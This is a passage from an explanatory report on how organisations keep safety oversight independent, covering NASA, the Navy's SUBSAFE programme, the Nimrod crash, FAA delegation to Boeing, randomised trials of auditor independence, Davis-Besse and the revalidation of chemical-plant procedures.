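In its report for 2024, the panel concluded that the Starliner decision showed NASA's commitment to safety was "unshaken". A year later, according to SpaceQ, it found that the failure to declare a mishap had weakened learning and spread accountability for safety too thinly. It also found that the contract had made it harder for NASA to assert its responsibility for the crew's safety. The panel recommended an unambiguous rule for declaring mishaps and contracts that give NASA enough technical insight.

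This was only a partial reversal. In its earlier report, the panel had already criticised unclear roles and predicted that investigators would find more to improve. In December 2025 it still praised senior leaders for paying attention to the problem. Even so, the panel probably gave the process too much credit in the first report because the crew was safe and the decision had proved wise.

The panel has since had reason to worry that NASA may not have enough engineers to exercise technical authority at all. About 4,000 civil servants, or 22% of the workforce, left in 2025. They included many engineers and safety specialists, according to Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026). Published notes on NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* put technical authority funding at $196.1 million in 2024 and $69.6 million in the plan for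 2026, a cut of almost two-thirds. If the MIT group was right that recruitment is an early sign of how well technical authority is working, the departures and the planned cut are worrying. Isaacman has since resumed hiring and begun to bring contractors' jobs back into NASA.

The panel, which can only advise, may also have influenced NASA. It concluded in its report for 2025 that NASA could not carry out the planned Artemis III Moon landing with appropriate margins of safety. Two days after the report came out, NASA announced major changes to the programme, although Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence. NASA will now use Artemis III to practise docking in Earth orbit, and has moved the first landing to Artemis IV, planned for 2028.

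In October 2026 the panel said it would ask NASA to re-examine that mission too. Smith reports that one of its concerns is how little NASA requires of the landers before they carry people. The plan calls for one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, but the lander does not have to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit.

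## Where else have safety authorities been separated from production?

The Columbia board modelled its proposal for NASA partly on the US Navy's Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). The Navy has run SUBSAFE since 1963 and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Britain set up an independent regulator for military aircraft in 2010, after a crash in Afghanistan. In US civil aviation, by contrast, Boeing employees do some certification work on the government's behalf.

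### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes what the Navy thinks happened. At least one joint in the seawater piping failed and flooded the engine room. Spray shorted the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

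The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel. It found 14% substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints may have been defective. Thresher still went to sea, and EB Landing's *Lessons From the Loss of USS Thresher (SSN 593)*, from the shipbuilder Electric Boat, lists schedule pressure among the causes of the loss.

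### What SUBSAFE covers

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months and issued its certification requirements that December. The programme is meant to keep seawater out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if any gets in. Fire, weapons and reactor safety belong to other programmes. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour more practical and easier to accept.

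The Navy bases certification on "objective quality evidence", which means statements of fact verifiable by observation, measurement or test, such as weld records and pressure-test forms signed by the people who did the work. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however well it was done. It also doesn't accept probabilistic estimates of risk, because they usually can't be verified. Under these rules, a manager would struggle to defend a doubtful seal by citing earlier successful missions, the way shuttle managers defended the O-rings.

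A submarine can also lose its certification. Anyone who opens up a certified system must document the repair and the tests that follow, and critical parts need periodic inspections. If these requirements are not met, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge unless headquarters grants a waiver.

### Three separate powers

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which oversees the building and maintenance of submarines, divides responsibility among three groups. Programme managers control cost and schedule but can choose only from design options the technical authority has approved. The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow departures from them. A safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE, audits compliance and can challenge both other groups.

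Before a submarine sails, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the other two groups in the room. According to Sullivan, any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. NASA's Chief Engineer and safety chief had no such power when they voted against launching STS-121.

In an interim report dated four weeks before Columbia's last launch, NASA (2002) suggested adopting the Navy's model for checking compliance. NASA described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures", because a submarine cannot enter service without certification.

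The separation was less complete than this outline suggests. For new submarines, the programme managers and the safety office reported through separate chains that met only at the Secretary of the Navy. For submarines already in service, both reported to the same deputy commander, who also certified submarines after major overhauls. NASA's centre directors were in a similar position to the deputy commander, so complete separation at every level cannot be the reason for SUBSAFE's record.

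### How the Navy found drift in its own programme

A typical SUBSAFE audit team has 20 to 30 people. About 80% come from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from headquarters. In some audits, the team examines one submarine's records and a sample of its equipment. In others, it examines an organisation's procedures and watches its staff at work. Auditors take useful ideas back to their own facilities. Every two years, people from the field audit headquarters.

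Until 1986 the Navy audited only individual submarines. It widened the audits that year because the SUBSAFE programme itself had drifted. NAVSEA had ordered an evaluation of the programme in 1984, and a senior group investigated further after several incidents involving SUBSAFE components. The loss of Challenger added urgency. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff who had begun to see standards as goals. Unlike most organisations in the literature on drift, the Navy discovered the problem through audits and minor incidents, and changed its checks without first losing a certified submarine.

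NAVSEA staff who work on submarines also attend compulsory training every year, where they watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Leveson told WHRO (2023) that SUBSAFE's success is now one of its biggest problems, because it is hard to keep people believing in a danger they have never seen.

### How unlikely is the Navy's record?

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more by now. If losses happen independently at a constant average rate, the chance of losing none since 1963 is e^−21, or less than one in a billion.

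This figure exaggerates the evidence for SUBSAFE, because submarines were already becoming safer. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-* gives the size of the fleet in most years up to 2001, so losses can be calculated per submarine-year (one submarine in service for one year). The table below uses the losses that *Engineering a Safer World* lists by name, which number 15 rather than the Navy's 16. One of the 15 came before the fleet figures begin.

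| Baseline period | Losses | Submarine-years | Losses expected in 1964–2001 at the same rate | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917–1963 | 14 | about 4,290 | 15 | 1 in 3 million |
| 1946–1963 | 3 | about 1,820 | 7.5 | 1 in 1,900 |

Even the second row is too favourable, because three losses are too few to establish a rate. A better test is to calculate the chance that all three would fall before 1964 if the risk had stayed the same from 1946 to 2001. The earlier years account for about 1,820 of the 6,400 submarine-years, so the chance is (1,820/6,400)^3, or 2.3%.

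The Navy's claim also excludes USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not certified. To get it back to sea sooner, the Chief of Naval Operations had allowed a shorter overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. The most likely cause of the loss was an explosion of one of its own torpedoes, which SUBSAFE would not have prevented. But the count of earlier losses includes every cause except combat, so a fair comparison should include Scorpion. The chance of seeing at most one of the four losses after 1963 is then about 7%.

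Submarines became much safer over the century, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. Nuclear submarines with modern hulls replaced older boats, and their reactor crews train for more than a year before they qualify. The fleet grew from an average of about 91 submarines in the earlier period to about 120 from 1964 to 2001, so the improvement did not come from having fewer boats. SUBSAFE also brought new hardware, including a better system for emergency surfacing and valves that the crew can close from a central panel, so some of its benefit may have come from better equipment rather than from the division of authority.

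### Three decades of false steel tests

The Navy's system relies on honest records. For 30 years a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied steel castings for submarine hulls, many of which had failed laboratory tests. The foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified the results, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). When Thomas pleaded guilty, the department said more than 240 batches were affected.

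The foundry's owner, Bradken, was the Navy's leading supplier of this kind of steel. It learned of the falsification in 2017 and later paid $10.9 million under an agreement to defer prosecution (Johnson, 2020). Bradken's internal controls had missed hundreds of false results, and the Navy's checks apparently missed them too.

NAVSEA's three groups were independent of one another, but for these castings they depended on test results from a laboratory run by the company selling the steel. Having an independent laboratory retest a random sample would have been a simple safeguard. If one result in ten was false, retesting 30 castings would have given a 96% chance of finding at least one bad casting.

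According to The Hill's *Supplier delivered bad steel to Navy for subs, say court documents*, prosecutors did not allege that the steel had caused any submarine part to fail, although the Navy had to spend more on maintenance. The Navy's record of losing no certified submarines therefore covers many years when suppliers delivered substandard steel for hulls. As Rasmussen's model would predict, because the other defences held, no one noticed that one had failed.

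### Nimrod XV230 and the Military Aviation Authority

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, exploded in flight over Afghanistan, killing 14 service personnel. Leaking fuel had come into contact with hot air, according to Bruxelles2's *Crash of the Nimrod XV230* (2009). Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review, concluded that the accident was avoidable and that a business culture had taken priority over airworthiness.

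Since 2002, British regulations had required military aircraft such as the Nimrod to have a "safety case", a document that identifies potentially catastrophic hazards and sets out how to control them. According to the review, as reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the contractor BAE Systems prepared the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod project team prepared the third, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The safety case was the best opportunity to find design flaws that had lain dormant for years, but the flaws remained. Haddon-Cave also thought that a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

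The people responsible for the aircraft had thus helped to judge its safety, and an independent adviser did not correct their mistakes. Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval in *Nimrod Review* that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. The ministry's main structural reform was the Military Aviation Authority, which opened on 1 April 2010 as a single, autonomous regulator of air safety across the armed forces. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the review had proposed that this regulator report directly to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

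Haddon-Cave also wanted outsiders to audit the regulator. They did so in 2012 and 2014, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*. These audits were meant to report whether the ministry had carried out the recommendations, not whether flying had become safer. A critic complains on the web page *The Military Aviation Authority* that the regulator's staff come mainly from the RAF and consultancies. The critic has a long-standing grievance against RAF leaders, which is a reason for some caution. If the complaint is accurate, though, the regulator is more independent of individual aircraft projects than of the service that flies most of the aircraft.

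### When the reviewer works for Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States, but it delegates part of the work to manufacturers through Organization Designation Authorization. AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reports that when the scheme began at Boeing, company employees gained the power to oversee tests and certify new designs for the FAA, while an FAA office reviewed their reports and audited the company's inspections. The FAA calls the Boeing unit an independent group within the company, although its members work for the company whose aircraft they approve.

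In 2019, after the second of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. These certificates are the last step in production and confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Investigators later blamed the crashes on new software, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). This was a flaw in the approved design, so checking each finished aircraft more independently would not have corrected it. The wider delegation scheme stayed in place, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years.

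The independent final check did not prevent the next failure either. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. By then the FAA had controlled all MAX certificates for more than four years, so it had presumably approved this aircraft itself. The agency responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026.

In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue the certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors (FAA, 2025). After reviewing eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that its inspectors and Boeing had made comparable findings about production quality, and Boeing resumed full responsibility for the certificates on 20 July 2026.

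Alternating weeks gave the FAA better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, since FAA and Boeing inspectors were checking the same company's aircraft over the same months. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and they may become less careful now that it has ended. Similar findings could also mean both groups missed the same faults. Only planted errors would have shown how many faults each group overlooked. The FAA gave no figures in its announcement.

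The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production and find problems sooner. That is reasonable after the panel accident, because a final check may come too late to find a hidden fault. The FAA also did more of the design review itself for the 737 MAX-7, a new version that it approved in August 2026. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

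### What makes separation effective

After Challenger, an outside team from the National Academy of Sciences had authority to reject NASA's technical changes, and it rejected the first two designs for repairing the O-ring joint. The House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2004) contrasts this team with the task group that NASA appointed after Columbia, which could apparently only advise. The Academy had offered to help again, but NASA apparently declined. NASA's Administrator worried that outside approval would blur managers' responsibility for safety. SUBSAFE addresses this concern by making the programme manager vouch for the submarine while letting others stop its certification.

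Officials with a veto need enough expertise to recognise a fault. SUBSAFE's technical authorities are specialists, and most of its auditors do similar work at other facilities. NAVSEA constantly has to replace its experts. It hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 but gained only 300 overall, and Sullivan still worried in 2003 that further staff cuts would weaken its oversight. The false steel tests and the panel accident also suggest that experts need to be involved at the right stage of production. In both cases, independent officials had authority over the finished product but did not catch a fault that arose earlier.

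How a safety authority is funded also matters, and the effect of who pays an auditor is one of the few parts of this subject that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. At NAVSEA, programme managers have a practical reason to keep the certifiers staffed, because a submarine cannot enter service without them. Separate funding did not protect NASA's technical authority from the large cut planned for 2026.

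SUBSAFE's limited remit probably helps it keep waivers rare, which the shuttle programme failed to do. But other programmes must deal with everything outside that remit, including fires such as the one aboard the submarine USS Bonefish in 1988.

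## Do outside and rotating reviewers find what insiders miss?

In a randomised trial in India, environmental auditors made about 80% fewer false reports of compliance when the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. Few remedies for drift have evidence this good. It is harder to tell which part of the arrangement reduced the false reports, because "independence" covers four things: who chooses the reviewer, who pays, how long the reviewer stays at one site, and whether anyone checks the reviewer's work.

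### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in air and water, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

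*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, whereas independent engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit.

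Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The trial covered the audits for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would recheck.
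4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges measured pollution at a sample of the remaining plants so that the researchers could check the accuracy of audits under both systems. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points. Auditors under the new system reported violations in about 32% of readings, compared with 17% under the old one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

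Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group influence it heavily. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

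The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant slightly exceeded a limit, but in over 70% of cases where it exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected serious consequences.

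Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant. They could not test whether the gains would last beyond two years, and they warned that the engineers doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. Better auditing also cannot help when a plant submits no audit, as happened with roughly 30% of plants in each group in a given year.

### Random safety inspections in California

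The Gujarat trial compared two kinds of outside review. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, tested whether a visit from an outside inspector makes a workplace safer than no visit. California had picked some workplaces for safety inspections at random, which created a natural experiment. The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not picked.

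Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of sales, jobs or wages. If both estimates are right, the average cost per injury fell by about 19%, which would fit a larger drop in serious injuries than in minor ones. But a few expensive claims can change the total cost a great deal, so the 26% estimate is less certain than the 9%.

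The state chose at random which workplaces to inspect, so this evidence is nearly as strong as that from a randomised trial. It does not show that outsiders do better than insiders, because the study had no comparison group of workplaces inspected as thoroughly by their own staff. The inspectors also represented a government that could penalise employers, so outside reviewers who can only advise, such as NASA's safety panel, might have less effect.

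### Auditors who return to the same factory

Many clothing and consumer brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, but these audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing company at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory and allowed for the fact that later audits tend to find fewer violations. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, the team reported 8% fewer than when the brand paid.

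Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on the problems they found last time and gradually adopt the managers' point of view. But nobody measured the true number of violations, so some returning auditors may also have correctly dismissed problems that a newcomer would have reported. The auditing company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, which makes the comparison more credible, but it did not assign them at random.

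Even if the whole 4% reflects missed violations, rotation is a modest remedy. The Gujarat reforms nearly doubled the share of readings that auditors reported as violations, although the two settings are too different to compare precisely.

Rotation can also do harm if the replacement is less skilled. Short and colleagues found that teams with more experienced auditors reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Each additional training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations. Replacing a returning auditor with a newcomer who had taken two fewer courses could therefore cancel most of the gain from rotation.

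In financial auditing, a new auditor has to learn the company's accounts, so frequent changes are more costly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in such fields may need assignments longer than a year. They also report that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, testified in favour of mandatory rotation. Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its 2002 reform of auditing. Rotation would have ended long relationships between auditors and their clients, but each new auditor would still have depended on the client for its fee.

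### Peer review and the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about 17 cm of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressure, and it was not designed to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a task force to find out why nobody had prevented this.

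The plant was subject to peer review, in which staff from across the industry examine each other's plants. US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the Chernobyl disaster, organises similar reviews internationally. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes INPO's effectiveness to its work with everyone from ordinary workers to senior executives, and notes that its first chief executive was an admiral from the nuclear navy.

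The blogger Devanney argues that INPO is more effective than the NRC because INPO's inspectors are experienced plant operators. Nuclear companies also share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, so each has a reason to want the others' plants to be safe. The plants fund INPO, but a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to it. A plant that dislikes its reviewers therefore cannot easily hire more lenient ones, which makes INPO a little like the central pool in Gujarat.

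Even so, INPO did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse. One likely reason is that peers tend to share the same beliefs. Much of the industry thought that leaking acid would dry into harmless crystals on the hot steel. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment*, a teaching note, concludes that no one had realized this kind of corrosion was possible. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, however, the NRC and the industry had considered the danger about ten years earlier, and tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could dissolve around 10 cm of steel a year. Few people at the NRC knew about those tests, so the failure was partly due to knowledge not being passed on.

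The plant's own reviewers did no better. In 2000, quality auditors praised staff for thoroughly cleaning acid deposits off the lid. They relied on a written report and did not look at the lid or at the videos of the work, which showed large deposits still in place. In 2001, a review board noted that a coolant leak was clogging the air coolers, which the staff already knew. Some third-party reviewers had also noticed the plant's history of leaks but did not connect the signs.

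### What the resident inspectors knew

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants full-time and limits how long they stay at one site so they do not grow too close to the staff. According to the NRC task force, the inspectors at Davis-Besse had most or all of the necessary facts by spring 2000. The reactor had been leaking from an unknown source for years. Rust particles were clogging the filters of radiation monitors, which meant steel was corroding somewhere. Staff had found acid deposits on the lid during three refuelling shutdowns in a row.

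The senior resident inspector heard about the deposits in 2000 but neither investigated them nor told his supervisor. He had reviewed the plant's corrosion programme favourably the year before and trusted it to deal with the deposits. This resembles the familiarity that Short and colleagues describe, and it shows that a reviewer's earlier judgement can hinder later scrutiny well before a limit of several years would require a new reviewer.

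Visiting inspectors missed the problem too. One examined a weld on the lid the same week staff filmed the deposits, and later could not remember seeing anything unusual. In early 2001, a visiting team checked how well the plant fixed its problems. The plant recorded thousands of problems a year, so the team used brief summaries to choose which to examine. The summary of the most important report mentioned acid leaking from holes around the lid but left out the amount, about 57 litres, and the red-brown colour, a sign of rust. No one at the NRC's regional office suggested that the team look into the leak.

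The visitors had no earlier judgement to defend, but they lacked the residents' knowledge of the plant. A better handover, such as a list from the residents of every unexplained problem that had lasted more than a year, might have given them both advantages. The plant's own staff also changed often. Three engineers had been responsible for the reactor's cooling system since 1995, and the task force blamed high turnover for a lack of continuity in examining the lid.

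Because the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, it sent its limited staff to plants that seemed to need them more. In 1999, as signs of a leak multiplied, inspectors spent 1,422 hours on Davis-Besse, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region. For about a year the plant had only one resident inspector. The NRC had treated a lack of known problems as a reason for less scrutiny, as the simulated managers did in the MIT model of NASA.

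A compulsory physical inspection finally led to the discovery. After another plant found dangerous cracks in 2001, the NRC asked operators to examine their nozzles. It drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until mid-February. During the inspection, a cracked nozzle tipped over while workers were repairing it, and they looked for the cause. The plant could have looked sooner if it had cut the larger access holes that engineers proposed in 1990. The existing holes gave a view of only 50–60% of the lid, but managers cancelled the work once and then postponed it at least 11 times.

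The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. In 2004, GAO reported that some of the weaknesses behind the Davis-Besse incident persisted, though both GAO and the NRC had identified them before.

### Which of the four variables matters most?

No one has tested all four variables separately in a randomised trial. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one, and because they expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant that can choose its auditor will reward leniency even if a central pool pays the fee. A higher fee alone gives auditors no reason to be honest, since they can keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. The best separate evidence for each variable is weaker:

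| Variable | Best separate evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | None outside the Gujarat package | Cannot be separated from the other changes |
| Who pays | 8% fewer violations reported when the supplier or its agent paid (Short and colleagues) | Not randomised, and true violations unknown |
| How long the reviewer stays | 4% fewer violations reported when an auditor returned (Short and colleagues) | Same weaknesses, and a small effect |
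| Whether anyone checks the reviewer | More accurate reports after rechecks and bonuses (Duflo and colleagues) | Timing not randomised |

The evidence is strongest for checking. When the Gujarat researchers tied pay to the rechecks in the second year, reported pollution at the plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. It had been falling until then. The timing suggests that the bonuses caused the rise, though something else could have changed at the same time. The colleges also began rechecking some of the plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. After that, auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked reported more accurately. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking can help even when nothing else about the arrangement changes.

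Of the three remedies that have been measured separately, rotation has the weakest evidence. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant was in force throughout the period when auditors were inventing results, and a new auditor had the same reasons to please the plant as the old one.

Rechecks do not need to be frequent. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of facing at least one. But someone must be able to check the facts separately, by measuring the smoke again or looking at the steel. That would have been easy at Davis-Besse, where anyone who compared the quality auditors' praise with the plant's own videos would have seen that the lid was still covered in acid.

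## Does regular revalidation keep procedures true to practice?

Revalidation, the scheduled checking of procedures, probably works best when reviewers go through the job with the people who do it, but the main US standard for chemical plants requires much less. No published study appears to have measured whether revalidation prevents accidents. A reviewer who stays in the office can make the same mistake as the quality auditors at Davis-Besse, who never looked at the reactor lid.

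### Two ways to close a gap

When practice and procedure differ, an organisation can correct either one. If workers skip a step that guards against a chemical, the plant should remove the step if it no longer uses the chemical, and otherwise make sure that workers follow it. Sometimes both practice and procedure need work, as with the AWACS handovers over Iraq, where a good review would have led commanders to write a procedure for helicopters and then make sure that crews used it.

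In *Working to rule or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) describe two views of rules. In the first, experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance, and the rule sets fixed limits on what workers may do, so departures are bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules develop locally, and a worker's skill is largely the ability to adapt them to varied situations. A reviewer who holds the first view will tend to correct the practice and may enforce a useless step, while one who holds the second will tend to correct the procedure, which can make a dangerous shortcut official.

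Hale and Borys try to combine the two views in a cycle of rule management. The people who will follow a rule help to write it and regularly discuss with their immediate supervisors how it is working. Supervisors take problems to technical, safety and legal experts, the organisation adapts the rule, and the monitoring starts again. Operators know which steps are awkward or impossible, while the experts are more likely to know that a step that looks pointless protects against something that happens once in twenty years.

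An organisation can correct practice by changing the job rather than telling people to try harder. Human Factors 101, a specialist website, recommends making the right way of doing a job quicker and easier than the shortcut, and redesigning the job where a rule is extremely hard to follow. In *Bending the rules*, Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016) identify four factors that predict whether people will break rules: an expectation that the work requires it, confidence that they can manage without the procedure, opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning. Revalidation could weaken the first factor by removing rules that nobody can follow, but it would do little about overconfidence.

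### How often the law requires a check

The main US scheme is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 for sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It combines three scheduled checks with a process for handling deliberate changes. Nuclear power and spaceflight have their own schemes.

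| Scheme | Interval | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures (OSHA) | Certification every year, and review as often as necessary | Whether the procedures are accurate and reflect current practice |
| Compliance audit (OSHA) | At least every three years | Whether the procedures are adequate and staff follow them |
| Hazard analysis (OSHA) | At least every five years | Whether the analysis matches the current process |
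| Management of change (OSHA) | Before each change | The technical basis for the change and its effect on safety |
| Periodic safety review of nuclear plants (European Union) | At least every ten years | Whether the plant still meets its design requirements, and what newer standards and experience suggest improving |
| NASA directives | Expiry, normally after five years, unless renewed | Whether the agency still needs the directive |

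OSHA requires employers to check every year that their procedures match practice, and to audit every three years whether workers follow those procedures. If the yearly check were the only requirement, an employer could pass by copying an unsafe shortcut into the procedure. Management of change should prevent that, because the employer must consider the safety effects of a new procedure before adopting it.

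But management of change starts only when someone proposes a change, and in procedural drift nobody does. If operators gradually stop taking a pressure reading, no form reaches the safety department. A scheduled check happens even when everyone believes nothing has changed, so it has a chance of catching the missing reading.

OSHA's standard requires the team that renews a hazard analysis to have expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one member must have experience of the process, but it does not specify how an employer should check operating procedures before certifying them. Employers must keep hazard analyses for the life of the process but only the two most recent audit reports, so an auditor may struggle to see a change that took fifteen years.

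A revalidation schedule also needs to cover waivers, such as those for the shuttle that NASA had left unreviewed for years before the loss of Columbia.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OSHA's intervals remain in force. In September 2025, OSHA listed an update of the standard among its long-term actions. The update was still on that list in 2026, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA regulatory agenda 2026*, so OSHA does not expect to act on it within a year.

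The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel scheme, whose strictest tier has almost the same accident-prevention requirements as OSHA's standard. EPA extended its rules in 2024, announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider them (Beveridge & Diamond, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*), and proposed on 24 February 2026 to withdraw many of the additions.

EPA's proposal lists no change to the review intervals, but it would remove or limit several requirements that make superficial reviews harder to hide, according to *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. EPA would either drop the 2024 requirements for outside audits or limit them to facilities that have two accidents within five years. Companies would no longer have to consult staff about a hazard analysis's recommendations or record why they rejected any of them,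 though OSHA would still require them to document how they resolved each one. EPA's web page *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, updated in August 2026, still described the changes as a proposal, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year.

EPA's proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), justifies the cuts partly by a lack of specific data showing that the current rules reduce accidents. This is a weak argument against rules so new, because several of the 2024 duties do not begin until May 2027 and EPA may withdraw them before they can produce any data. By EPA's own estimate, dropping outside audits would account for at most about 3% of the proposal's roughly $240 million in annual savings. The Gujarat trial is a reason to value outside audits, but its auditors were paid from a central pool, so the results may not apply to audits that a facility buys for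 itself.

### How a review becomes a signature

To use invented numbers, suppose a plant must certify 400 operating procedures every year. If going through each one on site takes two people three hours, the full set takes 2,400 person-hours, more than one employee works in a year. Reading each procedure for 15 minutes would take 100 hours. Both methods produce the same certificate, so a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to use the quicker one. The pressure to save effort that Rasmussen described acts on reviewers too. At worst, managers certify procedures they know little about, and the certificates can be wrong, as they were for the start-up procedures at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion.

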